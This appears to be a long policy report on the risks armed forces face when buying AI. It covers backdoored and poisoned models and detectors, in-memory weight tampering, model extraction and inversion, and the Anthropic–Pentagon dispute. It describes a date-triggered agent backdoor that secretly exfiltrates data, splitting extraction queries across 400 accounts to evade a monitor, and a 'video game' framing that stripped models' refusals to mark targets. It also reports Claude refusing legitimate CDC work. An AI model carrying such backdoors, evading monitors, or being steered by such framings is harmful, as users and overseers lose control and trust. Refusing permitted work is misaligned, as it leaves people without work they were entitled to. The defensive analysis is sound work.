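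*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) replies by considering an attacker whose hidden rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, like the orange squares. If those examples were enough to teach the model the rule, the same number is enough to teach it to a defender's model. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore always reconstruct the rule. This result does not apply to the backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, because their trainer tampers with the random numbers or the weights directly.

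Kaneko's defender needs examples of the trigger, which a navy that has never seen the orange square does not have. The result is most useful after an incident, when investigators have a few dozen pictures that the model misread and want to know what else would fool it. It also gives a buyer a reason to ask who could have planted a backdoor, because a hostile outsider who can only contribute data has weaker options than someone inside the supplier.

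In a few cases a defender can disarm a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for tasks in which the right answer for one input can be calculated from the right answers for several random inputs. The defender queries the model on the random inputs, which almost never contain the trigger, and calculates the answer from the results. The method needs only queries, but it doesn't work for tasks that lack this mathematical structure, such as identifying a ship in a photograph, because the right label can't be calculated from the labels of random other photographs.

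### Detectors and the access they need

Most real backdoors will be less perfect than the ones in these proofs, so practical detectors may be able to catch them. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, spent several years on such detectors in a programme called TrojAI. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast but less effective on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes far more computing, but the report describes it as arguably the more successful of the two.

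Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three signs of a backdoor. A backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of its poisoned training text when prompted with the markers of a chat format. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger often activates the backdoor as well as the whole trigger does. The scanner collects the repeated fragments and ranks them by how well they fit these signs.

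Other detectors need different amounts of access to the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads trigger words from the weights without running the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses further training and the model's internal activity to find phrases related to the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the meanings of a model's answers with those of normal answers, so it can work on a closed product, but only once the trigger has appeared. The table includes counts from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) for Microsoft's scanner.

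| Detector | Access needed | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Weights | Named a trigger word in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | Two small models; failed against an attacker who trained the model to evade it |
| Microsoft | Weights, and the ability to run the model | Found 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones | Works best when the trigger causes one fixed output |
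| Four best TrojAI detectors for language models | Weights | Perfect on strong backdoors | As low as guessing on weaker ones |
| *Activation-matched Finetuning* | Weights, and the ability to train | Found phrases close to the trigger | Those phrases did not set off the backdoor |
| *Semantic Drift Analysis* | Answers only | 92.5% accuracy, no false alarms | One backdoored model |

The TrojAI result should worry buyers most. Its "strong" backdoors worked more than 95% of the time, but an enemy who can paint a trigger on 50 ships may be content with one that works 60% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, detection performance varied widely. In an earlier round with smaller language models, however, weaker triggers barely reduced the detectors' scores, so they do not always make backdoors harder to detect.

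A clean scan is still some evidence that a model has no backdoor. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a model has one, and the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoors, as Microsoft's did, and raises no false alarms. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 800. But that miss rate comes from backdoors that researchers planted without trying to evade the scanner. Microsoft has published how its scanner works, which could help an enemy design a backdoor to evade it. If the scanner always misses that kind of backdoor, a clean result leaves the chance at 1 in 100.

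### What a buyer inherits

Few armed forces train a large model from scratch. They or a contractor usually take a commercial or open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. The model they start with comes with whatever its original training left in the weights. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to check all the public data and third-party models it relies on.

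Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor from a model. When Souly and colleagues trained further on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. Microsoft cites an earlier Anthropic study in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports better results from a specialised method that does not require the trigger, but Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

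Fine-tuning can itself activate a backdoor, as in work by Gloaguen and colleagues cited in *You Are the Trigger* (2026). A navy that tested such a model on delivery would find nothing wrong, and would then activate the backdoor by adapting the model to its own ships. The navy therefore has to test the adapted version too.

The trigger can also be a date. For *SilentCall* (2026), researchers trained an open-weight AI agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that one copy had a 2026 date and an extra command that sent data to an outsider. When the 2026 date is present, the agent gives the user the same reply it otherwise would, but also sends the data in the background. Acceptance trials held in 2025 would have missed this, however many questions the testers asked. The researchers propose a guard that checks the agent's commands during use. It needs neither the weights nor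 the training data, so an operator could add one to a closed product.

Some inherited faults are accidents. TrojAI's researchers found that models develop "natural Trojans" when they learn a false shortcut, such as linking cows with grass. If most tankers in the training pictures had tugs beside them, the ship model might classify anything beside a tug as a tanker. An enemy who discovers the shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. A buyer with the weights can look for planted and natural Trojans with the same tools, while a buyer of a hosted model depends on the supplier to look.

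### Weights altered in memory

An attacker can alter a model while it runs, even if it was sound on delivery. In October 2026 Eclypsium, a US hardware security company, demonstrated this on a computing platform made by Nvidia, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Its researchers remotely altered a model's weights, which greatly raised the probability the model gave to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, the altered system told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers say the user sees no sign of it.

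A server loads a model's weights from storage into memory before using them. For speed, some of the server's components can read and write this memory without going through the main processor. One is the data processing unit, a small computer that helps run the data centre. An attacker who controls it can change the weights in memory. The stored file stays intact, so checking it later will not reveal the change.

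To carry out the attack, an attacker generally needs to be on a network that reaches the data processing unit or the baseboard management controller, a small computer through which administrators manage a server remotely. Certain security settings must also be off. Nvidia told CNN that it had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing the industry did not already know. It also said that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN called them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attack was fundamentally the same as others of its type.

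Nvidia's reply and Eclypsium's claim can both be true, because a known attack still works wherever nobody has applied the known remedy. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes a different attack, which disturbs a graphics card's memory until stored bits flip and can give the attacker control of the whole server. It also works only when memory protection is off, which is the default.

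Attackers can also realistically get the access they need. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in such controllers and wrote working exploits for nine. Cyber Security News reports that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a flaw in one of these controllers to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, a talk by Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov, describes bypassing the start-up protection of BlueField-3, one of NVIDIA's data processing units, and attacking the server from there. NVIDIA says that attackers cannot tamper with the security rules its data processing units enforce, even on a compromised server. That claim mainly concerns the successor, BlueField-4, so the talk does not refute it, but a buyer should ask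 for an independent test.

Random damage to a model is easier to notice than the targeted change Eclypsium warns of. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* describes an experiment in which flipped bits cut a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 1%. An operator would soon stop using a model that inaccurate, but a commander might accept an altered model's somewhat higher estimate of the risk of invasion. The change would also disappear when the server next reloaded the model from storage, leaving investigators little to examine.

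Someone who can alter the chip can hide part of a backdoor there and the rest in the model. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes a backdoor split this way, which tests of the model alone do not detect.

### Copying a model

In model extraction, an attacker queries a model and trains a copy on its answers. The copy is much like the substitutes used to design evasion attacks. Some suppliers watch for suspicious patterns of queries, and *AI Model Extraction Attacks* tests how well this monitoring works. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, several of whom work for the defence company Thales, presented the paper at a military communications conference in May 2026.

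Researchers attacked a model with 2,500 queries while PRADA, a published defence, looked for unnatural patterns. PRADA analyses each user's queries separately, and only after that user has sent 50. When the researchers spread the attack over 400 accounts, each account sent only six or seven queries, so PRADA never began its analysis. Pooling all users' queries exposed the attack again, but the researchers then hid it among ordinary queries that made up 99% of the attacker's traffic.

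| Test | Attack queries flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One account | 46% | 100% |
| 400 accounts, judged separately | 0% | None |
| 400 accounts, judged together | 83% | 100% |
| The same, with 99% ordinary queries | 99% | 1% |

In the last test the defence flagged almost everything, so 99 alarms in 100 were false. The target model recognised handwritten digits, so the results are weak evidence of how many queries it would take to copy a large commercial model, but better evidence about the monitoring. A state could easily open 400 accounts on a public service, but could hardly do so on a classified network, where administrators know every user.

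An enemy who captures a drone can query its model as often as they like, without an account and with no supplier watching. If they can extract the weights, they have white-box access. Encrypting the stored weights helps, but the drone has to decrypt them to use them. PYMNTS's *AI Signal Vulnerability May Invite Model Theft* reports that researchers held a probe near a small Google AI chip and recovered the structure of its model with up to 99.91% accuracy. Popular Science's *How hackers can break into AI servers with an off-the-shelf antenna* reports that others did so through a wall, using signals from a graphics processor, with up to 97.6% accuracy. The structure reveals much less than the weights would, but it helps an enemy build a good substitute. When an order is as large as the 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine, the operator should expect the enemy to obtain some that still work.

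### Recovering what a model learned

Model inversion uses a model to reconstruct its training data. For an image model, an attacker starts with any picture and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the model's score for one label. The picture gradually comes to resemble what the model associates with that label. A second AI model, trained on public pictures, keeps it realistic.

Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, built a tool that lets military testers measure this risk before a model enters service. It reconstructs pictures for each label, has another AI model describe them, and calculates four scores:

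- how often an independent classifier recognises the reconstructed pictures;
- how often the written descriptions reveal the right label;
- how often an AI model matches the pictures to the right label;
- how well a copy trained partly on the pictures does the original's job.

The average is the risk score, with anything above 65% counted as high and below 55% as low. Of three common designs trained on the same ten everyday categories, VGG16 was high-risk, MobileNetV2 medium and ResNet50 low. A buyer could reduce leakage by choosing a different design, although three designs and one data set are weak evidence for a general rule. Making 100 reconstructions per label instead of 10 did not raise the risk.

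A model can have a high score without giving an enemy the original photographs. VGG16 scored worst overall, yet its reconstructions captured the look of each category least accurately. The model mainly leaked the list of things it could recognise. The matching test also made the attacker's work easier by offering the correct labels as options. But the list alone could matter in war. An enemy who learns that a captured drone can recognise one rare type of launcher knows that his opponent has pictures of it, and can start hiding the launcher. The fastest version of a more intrusive method, which tries to recover particular training pictures, took about 12 hours on two old graphics cards, so the computing needed would not deter an army.

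Training on classified data, as in the Pentagon plan reported by The Decoder, would make the theft of a model's weights more damaging. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and Microsoft's scanner uses this to recover poisoned examples. Anyone who stole the weights could therefore also obtain fragments of the classified data.

### What the safeguards prove

The simplest safeguard is a record of what went into the model. Cyber Security News describes guidance from the G7 governments on such a record, which covers the model, its data sets, the infrastructure and security properties, among other things. When researchers discover that someone has poisoned a public data set, an operator with a good record can find out within minutes which of its models used it, instead of having to ask every supplier. But a record shows only what the supplier wrote down, and a supplier can list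 a data set of two million ship photographs without anyone having checked it for the 300 with orange squares.

A signature on the weights gives much firmer proof, but only that the file is the one the supplier signed. The supplier computes a short fingerprint of the file, which changes if even one weight does, and signs it with a secret key. By checking the signature, a navy can confirm that nobody swapped or altered the file on the way. The signature does not show that the model was sound when the supplier signed it, so a model that already had a backdoor would pass the check. Checking the stored file also does not detect a change made later in memory, such as the one Eclypsium demonstrated.

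Hardware attestation is meant to let a remote user check a running machine. A chip measures the software as it loads and signs a report with a built-in key, and the user compares the report with the expected values. This can show that the approved software started on a genuine chip with its protections on. If the report includes the memory protection setting, the check would catch a server where someone had left that protection off. A report made at start-up does not show that the weights are still unchanged an hour later.

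Attestation also depends on the chip's key staying secret. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an attack called TEE.fail defeats the protected modes of Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips in about three minutes. The attacker must place a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard and control the operating system. None of the three companies promises protection against physical attacks, which may be acceptable for a guarded data centre but not for a captured drone. The New Indian Express' *AI chips inside everyday devices emerge as new cyber risk* reports another flaw, since patched, that could have let a dishonest cloud provider forge attestations on AMD servers.

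Query limits provide the weakest assurance, because they show only that no single account exceeded its permitted number of queries. That slows an amateur but, as the 400 accounts showed, may not stop a state. Limits work better where the operator controls who has an account, and they don't help once the enemy has the device. The safest way to protect secret training data is to keep it out of any model that may be captured. A drone over enemy territory could carry a model trained on material the enemy already knows about, while a model trained on surveillance reports stays in the data centre.

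## How far does the operator depend on the supplier after delivery?

An operator can depend on its supplier long after a model has arrived intact and without a backdoor. The supplier may change the model, stop offering it, forbid some uses or be the only organisation able to repair it. In 2026 this dependence led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Two federal courts have since ruled on the dispute under different laws and reached opposite results.

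### What the supplier can still do

Suppliers can change a model they host whenever they like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and withdrew it within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. That August the company removed older models from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought one back after users complained. A headquarters that had tested its procedures with one of the removed models would have had to test them again.

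A host can also cut a customer off. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft said its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

An isolated classified network has no connection to the supplier, so the operator's staff have to bring in any new software themselves. This isolation reduces the supplier's influence but does not eliminate it.

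| Means of influence | Model hosted by the supplier | Copy on an isolated classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The supplier can change the model's behaviour overnight | Nothing changes until the operator installs a new version |
| Withdrawal of a version | The supplier can retire it | The copy keeps working, though the licence may run out |
| Hosting | The supplier can limit or end access | Control passes to whoever runs the data centre, perhaps another company |
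| Terms of use | The supplier can watch for breaches and close accounts | The terms still bind the operator in law, but the supplier cannot see breaches |
| Trained refusals | Persist | Persist |
| Knowledge of how to repair the model | Stays with the supplier | Stays with the supplier, who also cannot see the inputs that failed |

Trained refusals persist after delivery because they are part of the model's weights. During training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, and the operator has no switch to turn that tendency off. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists this training as one of three protections on the commercial version of Claude, along with a usage policy and software that monitors prompts and can intervene. On Claude Gov, the version for national security customers,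 the monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and the usage policy is purely contractual, so only training could make the model itself decline a task.

The order also describes refusals that got in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix this. Nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice, but it needed the supplier's help to get its work done.

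A model can be harder to repair on a classified network than on a public one. Suppose the invented navy's model starts labelling a new class of frigate as a tanker. The supplier knows which data and settings produced the model, but unless the navy shares its pictures of the frigate, the supplier has to work from a written description of the fault.

### Two forbidden uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the district court, the policy for this work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

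In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His objection to autonomous weapons was mainly technical. In a statement quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, he said that the most advanced systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that Anthropic had offered to help the department improve them. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

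Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered in January 2026 that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. He told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. The argument for his position is that the armed forces already answer to the law and elected leaders and should not also need a company's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time to request an exception. The court described this as an offer of exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. Even so, a commander who had to request an exception during an attack would depend heavily on the company's response.

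On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the designation implies that the product is dangerous, while compelling its supply implies that the military needs it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He made the designation formal on 3 March.

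### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael set out the government's case in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model could degrade as the company introduced new data. He argued that the department would be operating a black box controlled by a hostile party, possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

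Anthropic answered that it has no technical control over a model after delivery. It gave evidence that a deployed model is static and that it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see the department's prompts. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and outside cloud companies test before approving it. The district court found that the government had not rebutted any of this. That finding is no substitute for an independent inspection, but the department had a strong motive to find a remote connection and was well placed to look for one, so its failure to produce any evidence of one gives Anthropic's account considerable support.

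By the summer the government was arguing instead that Anthropic could secretly alter a model before delivering it. Isolation does not protect against this, because the change would arrive with the weights. Work on undetectable backdoors suggests that testing might not find it either. But the same is true of every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government distinguished Anthropic from other suppliers on the grounds that the department no longer trusted it.

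Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group that supports the department's position, argues that even without sabotage, a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, because planners need to know before an operation whether the software will perform its tasks. They can plan around a restriction written into a contract, but they may discover an undeclared one only when the model refuses a task.

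### The rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts. On 26 March 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the California district court temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's directive and the designation under the older statute. She did not require the department to use Claude and left it free to change suppliers lawfully.

The challenge to the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the court refused to suspend the designation, although it acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against judges managing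 how the department obtains AI during a war. The department could therefore continue removing Claude.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the older statute did not apply, because it covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and nothing in the record suggested that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

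The appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the 2018 act has a broader definition, covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but considered them irrelevant, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

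For now, the department may exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, while other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests. If the majority's reading survives, the department could treat those refusals as a supply chain risk too, provided it found that removing the product was necessary for national security.

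### What the replacement took

On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products. According to an October BBC report, the department said in September that it had stopped using them, including in Maven. The removal therefore took about six months, even though the president had ordered it and rival products were already available. In the meantime, US forces reportedly used Claude within Maven in the war with Iran. The department kept using a product it officially considered a danger because removing it at once would have disrupted work that relied on it.

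Connecting a different model to the same software may take only days, but rebuilding the prompts, tool connections, user training and test results fitted to the old one takes longer. A new model makes different mistakes, so an analyst who had learned to double-check Claude's place names, for example, might now need to watch for wrong dates. A new supplier also needs security approval, which adds to the delay. Anthropic's clearance for classified work took 18 months, so a department without approved alternatives could hardly have met the deadline.

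Trade associations told the district court that their members had to re-engineer products to keep their defence contracts, and had received no clear guidance on work that Claude had only helped to produce. A contractor can search its software for connections to Claude, but may have no record of which lines of code an engineer wrote with Claude's help two years ago.

The department has published no total cost. Anthropic told the court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but that is an interested party's estimate of its own loss, not of the government's cost for the replacement. The department also hasn't published Maven's error rates before and after the change. If the replacement misses more launchers or marks more civilian buildings, that could matter far more than the engineering cost.

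### A refusal that depends on the wording

In November 2026 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, published *Frontier Models Have Few Guardrails Around Autonomous Weapons*, by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov. The paper examined how reliable trained refusals are in military tasks, covering 14 models. The researchers created an imaginary battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians, villages and ambulances, and produced nearly 200 images of it in the style of drone footage. They asked each model to mark potential military targets, then asked again, describing the task as part of a video game.

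The table gives the share of replies in which three models marked at least one target, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* (2026) and Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*.

| Model | Ordinary request | Described as a video game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 17% | 90% |
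| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36% | 82% |

These are not strictly refusal rates, since a model could also reply that it saw no target. But the battlefield was the same in both conditions, so refusals probably account for most of the difference. Some models often marked a target without persuasion. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 71% of ordinary replies, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 78%. According to Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, about half of the 14 models identified targets straight away, and almost all did so when told it was a game.

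Vals also reported a refusal rate directly, in an experiment with a fixed sequence of images. Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 90% of the time, but only 20% after the researchers altered the images to look more like a game. It had readily marked targets in the main test, so the setting evidently matters a great deal. The suppliers' separate safety filters blocked none of the requests.

Some models repeatedly and wrongly marked ambulances, medics, journalists in press vests and surrendering soldiers. The researchers also showed the models satellite images from 2024 and 2025 of Minab in Iran, where an elementary school stands next to a military complex but has been separated from it by a wall for years. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 ordinary trials and in 23 of 32 trials that described the task as a game, a difference too small to mean anything. OpenAI's three models never marked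 it in ordinary trials, but did so in 28%, 41% and 34% of the game trials, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*. Their 0% in ordinary trials is hard to interpret, because a model that refuses the task gets the same score as one that recognises a school.

A US strike hit the Minab school on 28 February 2026. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, using Iranian figures that nobody has independently verified. The Vals experiment does not show that any AI model helped select the school. Amodei told Bloomberg in June that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played a part. This fits the court's finding that the company cannot see how the department uses Claude. He added that using Claude in this way would not have crossed either of the company's red lines.

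UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* notes that Vals tested public versions of the models, and that versions supplied to armed forces may behave differently. Vals also did not measure how accurately a weapon using these models would find targets, and general-purpose models are still too slow and too large for most drones. Vals sees a more immediate risk that someone could use the models to label large amounts of combat video and then train a smaller targeting system on the labelled video. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that their rules prohibit such uses and that they are developing further safeguards.

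The results suggest that trained refusals serve neither side of the Anthropic dispute well. A company that wants to keep its model out of targeting can't rely on a refusal that one false sentence removes. On a public service it can at least ban the user, but on a classified network it would never see the sentence. A commander who wants the model to work can't rely on it either, because an honest description of a lawful task may get a refusal where a false one gets an answer, and a similar request tomorrow may get a different response. Staff could call every task a game, but that is a poor remedy because in the Minab trials the description that ended the refusals also produced marks on a school. An enemy might also provoke refusals by planting text that makes a routine task look forbidden.

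### Ways to depend less

A second supplier gives the operator an alternative if the first one withdraws. But the second model is useful at short notice only if the operator has already installed and tested it and staff have practised with it. A navy, for example, could send one picture in ten to a reserve model, so that it would have a recent error rate for that model before it needed to switch. It would have to pay for two sets of tests, and would gain little if both products were built on the same base model or ran in the same company's data centre.

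Freezing a model keeps earlier test results relevant, and the copy of Claude on the department's networks was already frozen. But freezing also preserves every flaw and refusal, so an enemy who finds a deck pattern that fools the ship-recognition model can keep using it until the operator replaces the model.

In an escrow arrangement, a third party holds the model's weights and releases them to the operator if, for example, the supplier goes bankrupt or ends support. Escrow would have added little in the Anthropic dispute, because the department already had working copies on its systems and the two sides disagreed about permitted uses and trust. It would help with repairs only if it also covered the training data, code and settings, and the operator had engineers who understood them. Suppliers will resist handing over their most valuable property, and the store would be a target for theft.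 The contract should specify whether a dispute over terms of use triggers a release.

*Open-weight models.* According to Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, open models are only a few months behind closed ones. That lag hardly matters for ship recognition, though it might for cyber defence. An operator can keep an open model indefinitely and retrain it to remove refusals. However, the enemy can download the same weights, and the publisher may not release the next version, in which case the operator has to fix the model itself or hire someone who can.

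A government that builds its own model decides what goes into it and when it changes. A navy could reasonably train a ship classifier on its own photographs. A large language model needs more chips, money and specialist staff than most governments can provide, and a state-built one would not have the millions of daily users who expose faults in commercial products.

For narrow recognition tasks, an open-weight or state-built model looks like the better choice, because the operator can repair it and gives up little performance. For large language models, keeping a frozen version and a tested alternative from another supplier seems more realistic. The operator can check whether the alternative works by switching off the main model for a day during an exercise.

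US allies depend on Washington as well as on the supplier. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, attributes the Anthropic dispute to a structural feature of how armed forces now use AI and expects similar conflicts elsewhere. NATO and Britain both have agreements with Palantir, but neither had a say in the US government's order to remove Claude from its own systems. If their software had relied on Claude, that order could have forced them to replace Claude or maintain a separate version of the software.

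In March 2025, after a decision by the US administration, the US satellite company Maxar temporarily suspended Ukrainian users' access to images provided through a US government programme. Some allies are therefore looking for suppliers closer to home. In January 2026, France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with the French company Mistral AI. Using a French supplier removes the risk that the US government will order a US company to stop serving French forces, but Mistral too trains its models on American chips.

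## How much can testing from the outside establish?

An operator that has neither a model's weights nor control over its updates can still send it inputs and count its mistakes. The navy in the invented example could show its ship-recognition model thousands of vessels without knowing anything about the model's design. The count supports a definite statistical claim, as long as the test resembles real use and the model behaves the same way in both. An opponent can make real use differ from the test, and some language models no longer reliably behave the same way when tested as when used.

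### What a run without errors proves

Suppose the model mislabels each ship with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it labels n ships correctly in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The supplier claims that p is below 1 in 1,000. The navy wants a test that a model with p = 0.001 or worse would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time, so it needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

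For p = 0.001, the test requires 2,995 ships without an error. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p. If n tests produce no errors, they support the claim, at 95% confidence, that p is below about 3/n.

People often misread that figure as a 95% chance that the model is good. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to calculate the chance of future success directly. In their calculation, if an observer with no earlier knowledge of a system has seen it run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). By this formula, a model that has labeled 2,995 ships correctly in a row has only an even chance of labeling the next 2,995 all correctly, and about a 94% chance of making no errors on a patrol that meets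 200 ships.

A test that allows no errors often fails good models. A model that errs on one ship in 2,000, half the maximum rate the supplier claims, would pass only about 22% of the time. The navy can allow one error if it tests about 4,740 ships, or two if it tests about 6,300. The hypothetical trial with 5 errors among 4,000 ships is compatible with a true error rate as high as 2.6 in 1,000.

Calculating how many tests are needed is easier than running a valid trial. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second records 2,995 pictures in about 100 seconds, but if they all show the same tanker, they amount to something much closer to one test. Littlewood and Strigini also require test cases that are statistically representative of operational use, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment into a prediction for another. Testers also have to know what each ship really was,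 because if their own records are wrong for 1 ship in 500, they cannot confirm an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

A supplier can also pass the test by trying many models until one passes. If 20 models each average one error per 1,000 ships, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The navy should ask how many versions the supplier tried, and reserve test pictures that the supplier has never seen.

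### Failures too rare to test for

For some functions, 1 error in 1,000 is far too many. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the most often quoted requirement is the civil aviation limit of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The limit is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the same 3/p rule, showing that a system meets this limit would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

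In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli work through a slightly different requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, more than a million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years. They conclude that statistical methods cannot establish this level of reliability for life-critical real-time software.

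Fixing faults as they appear doesn't overcome the limits of testing, because frequent faults show up first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they see no way to rule that out except another long run without failures. The problem is worse for a neural network because the supplier usually fixes it by retraining, which can alter every weight. The navy therefore cannot simply apply its earlier error-free test results to the retrained network.

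Faster computers have since made much longer tests possible. Reviewing their own argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing, but point out that doubt then shifts to the simulator and to whatever judges the results. For example, testing the ship model on a million artificial pictures would mainly show how well it labels artificial pictures.

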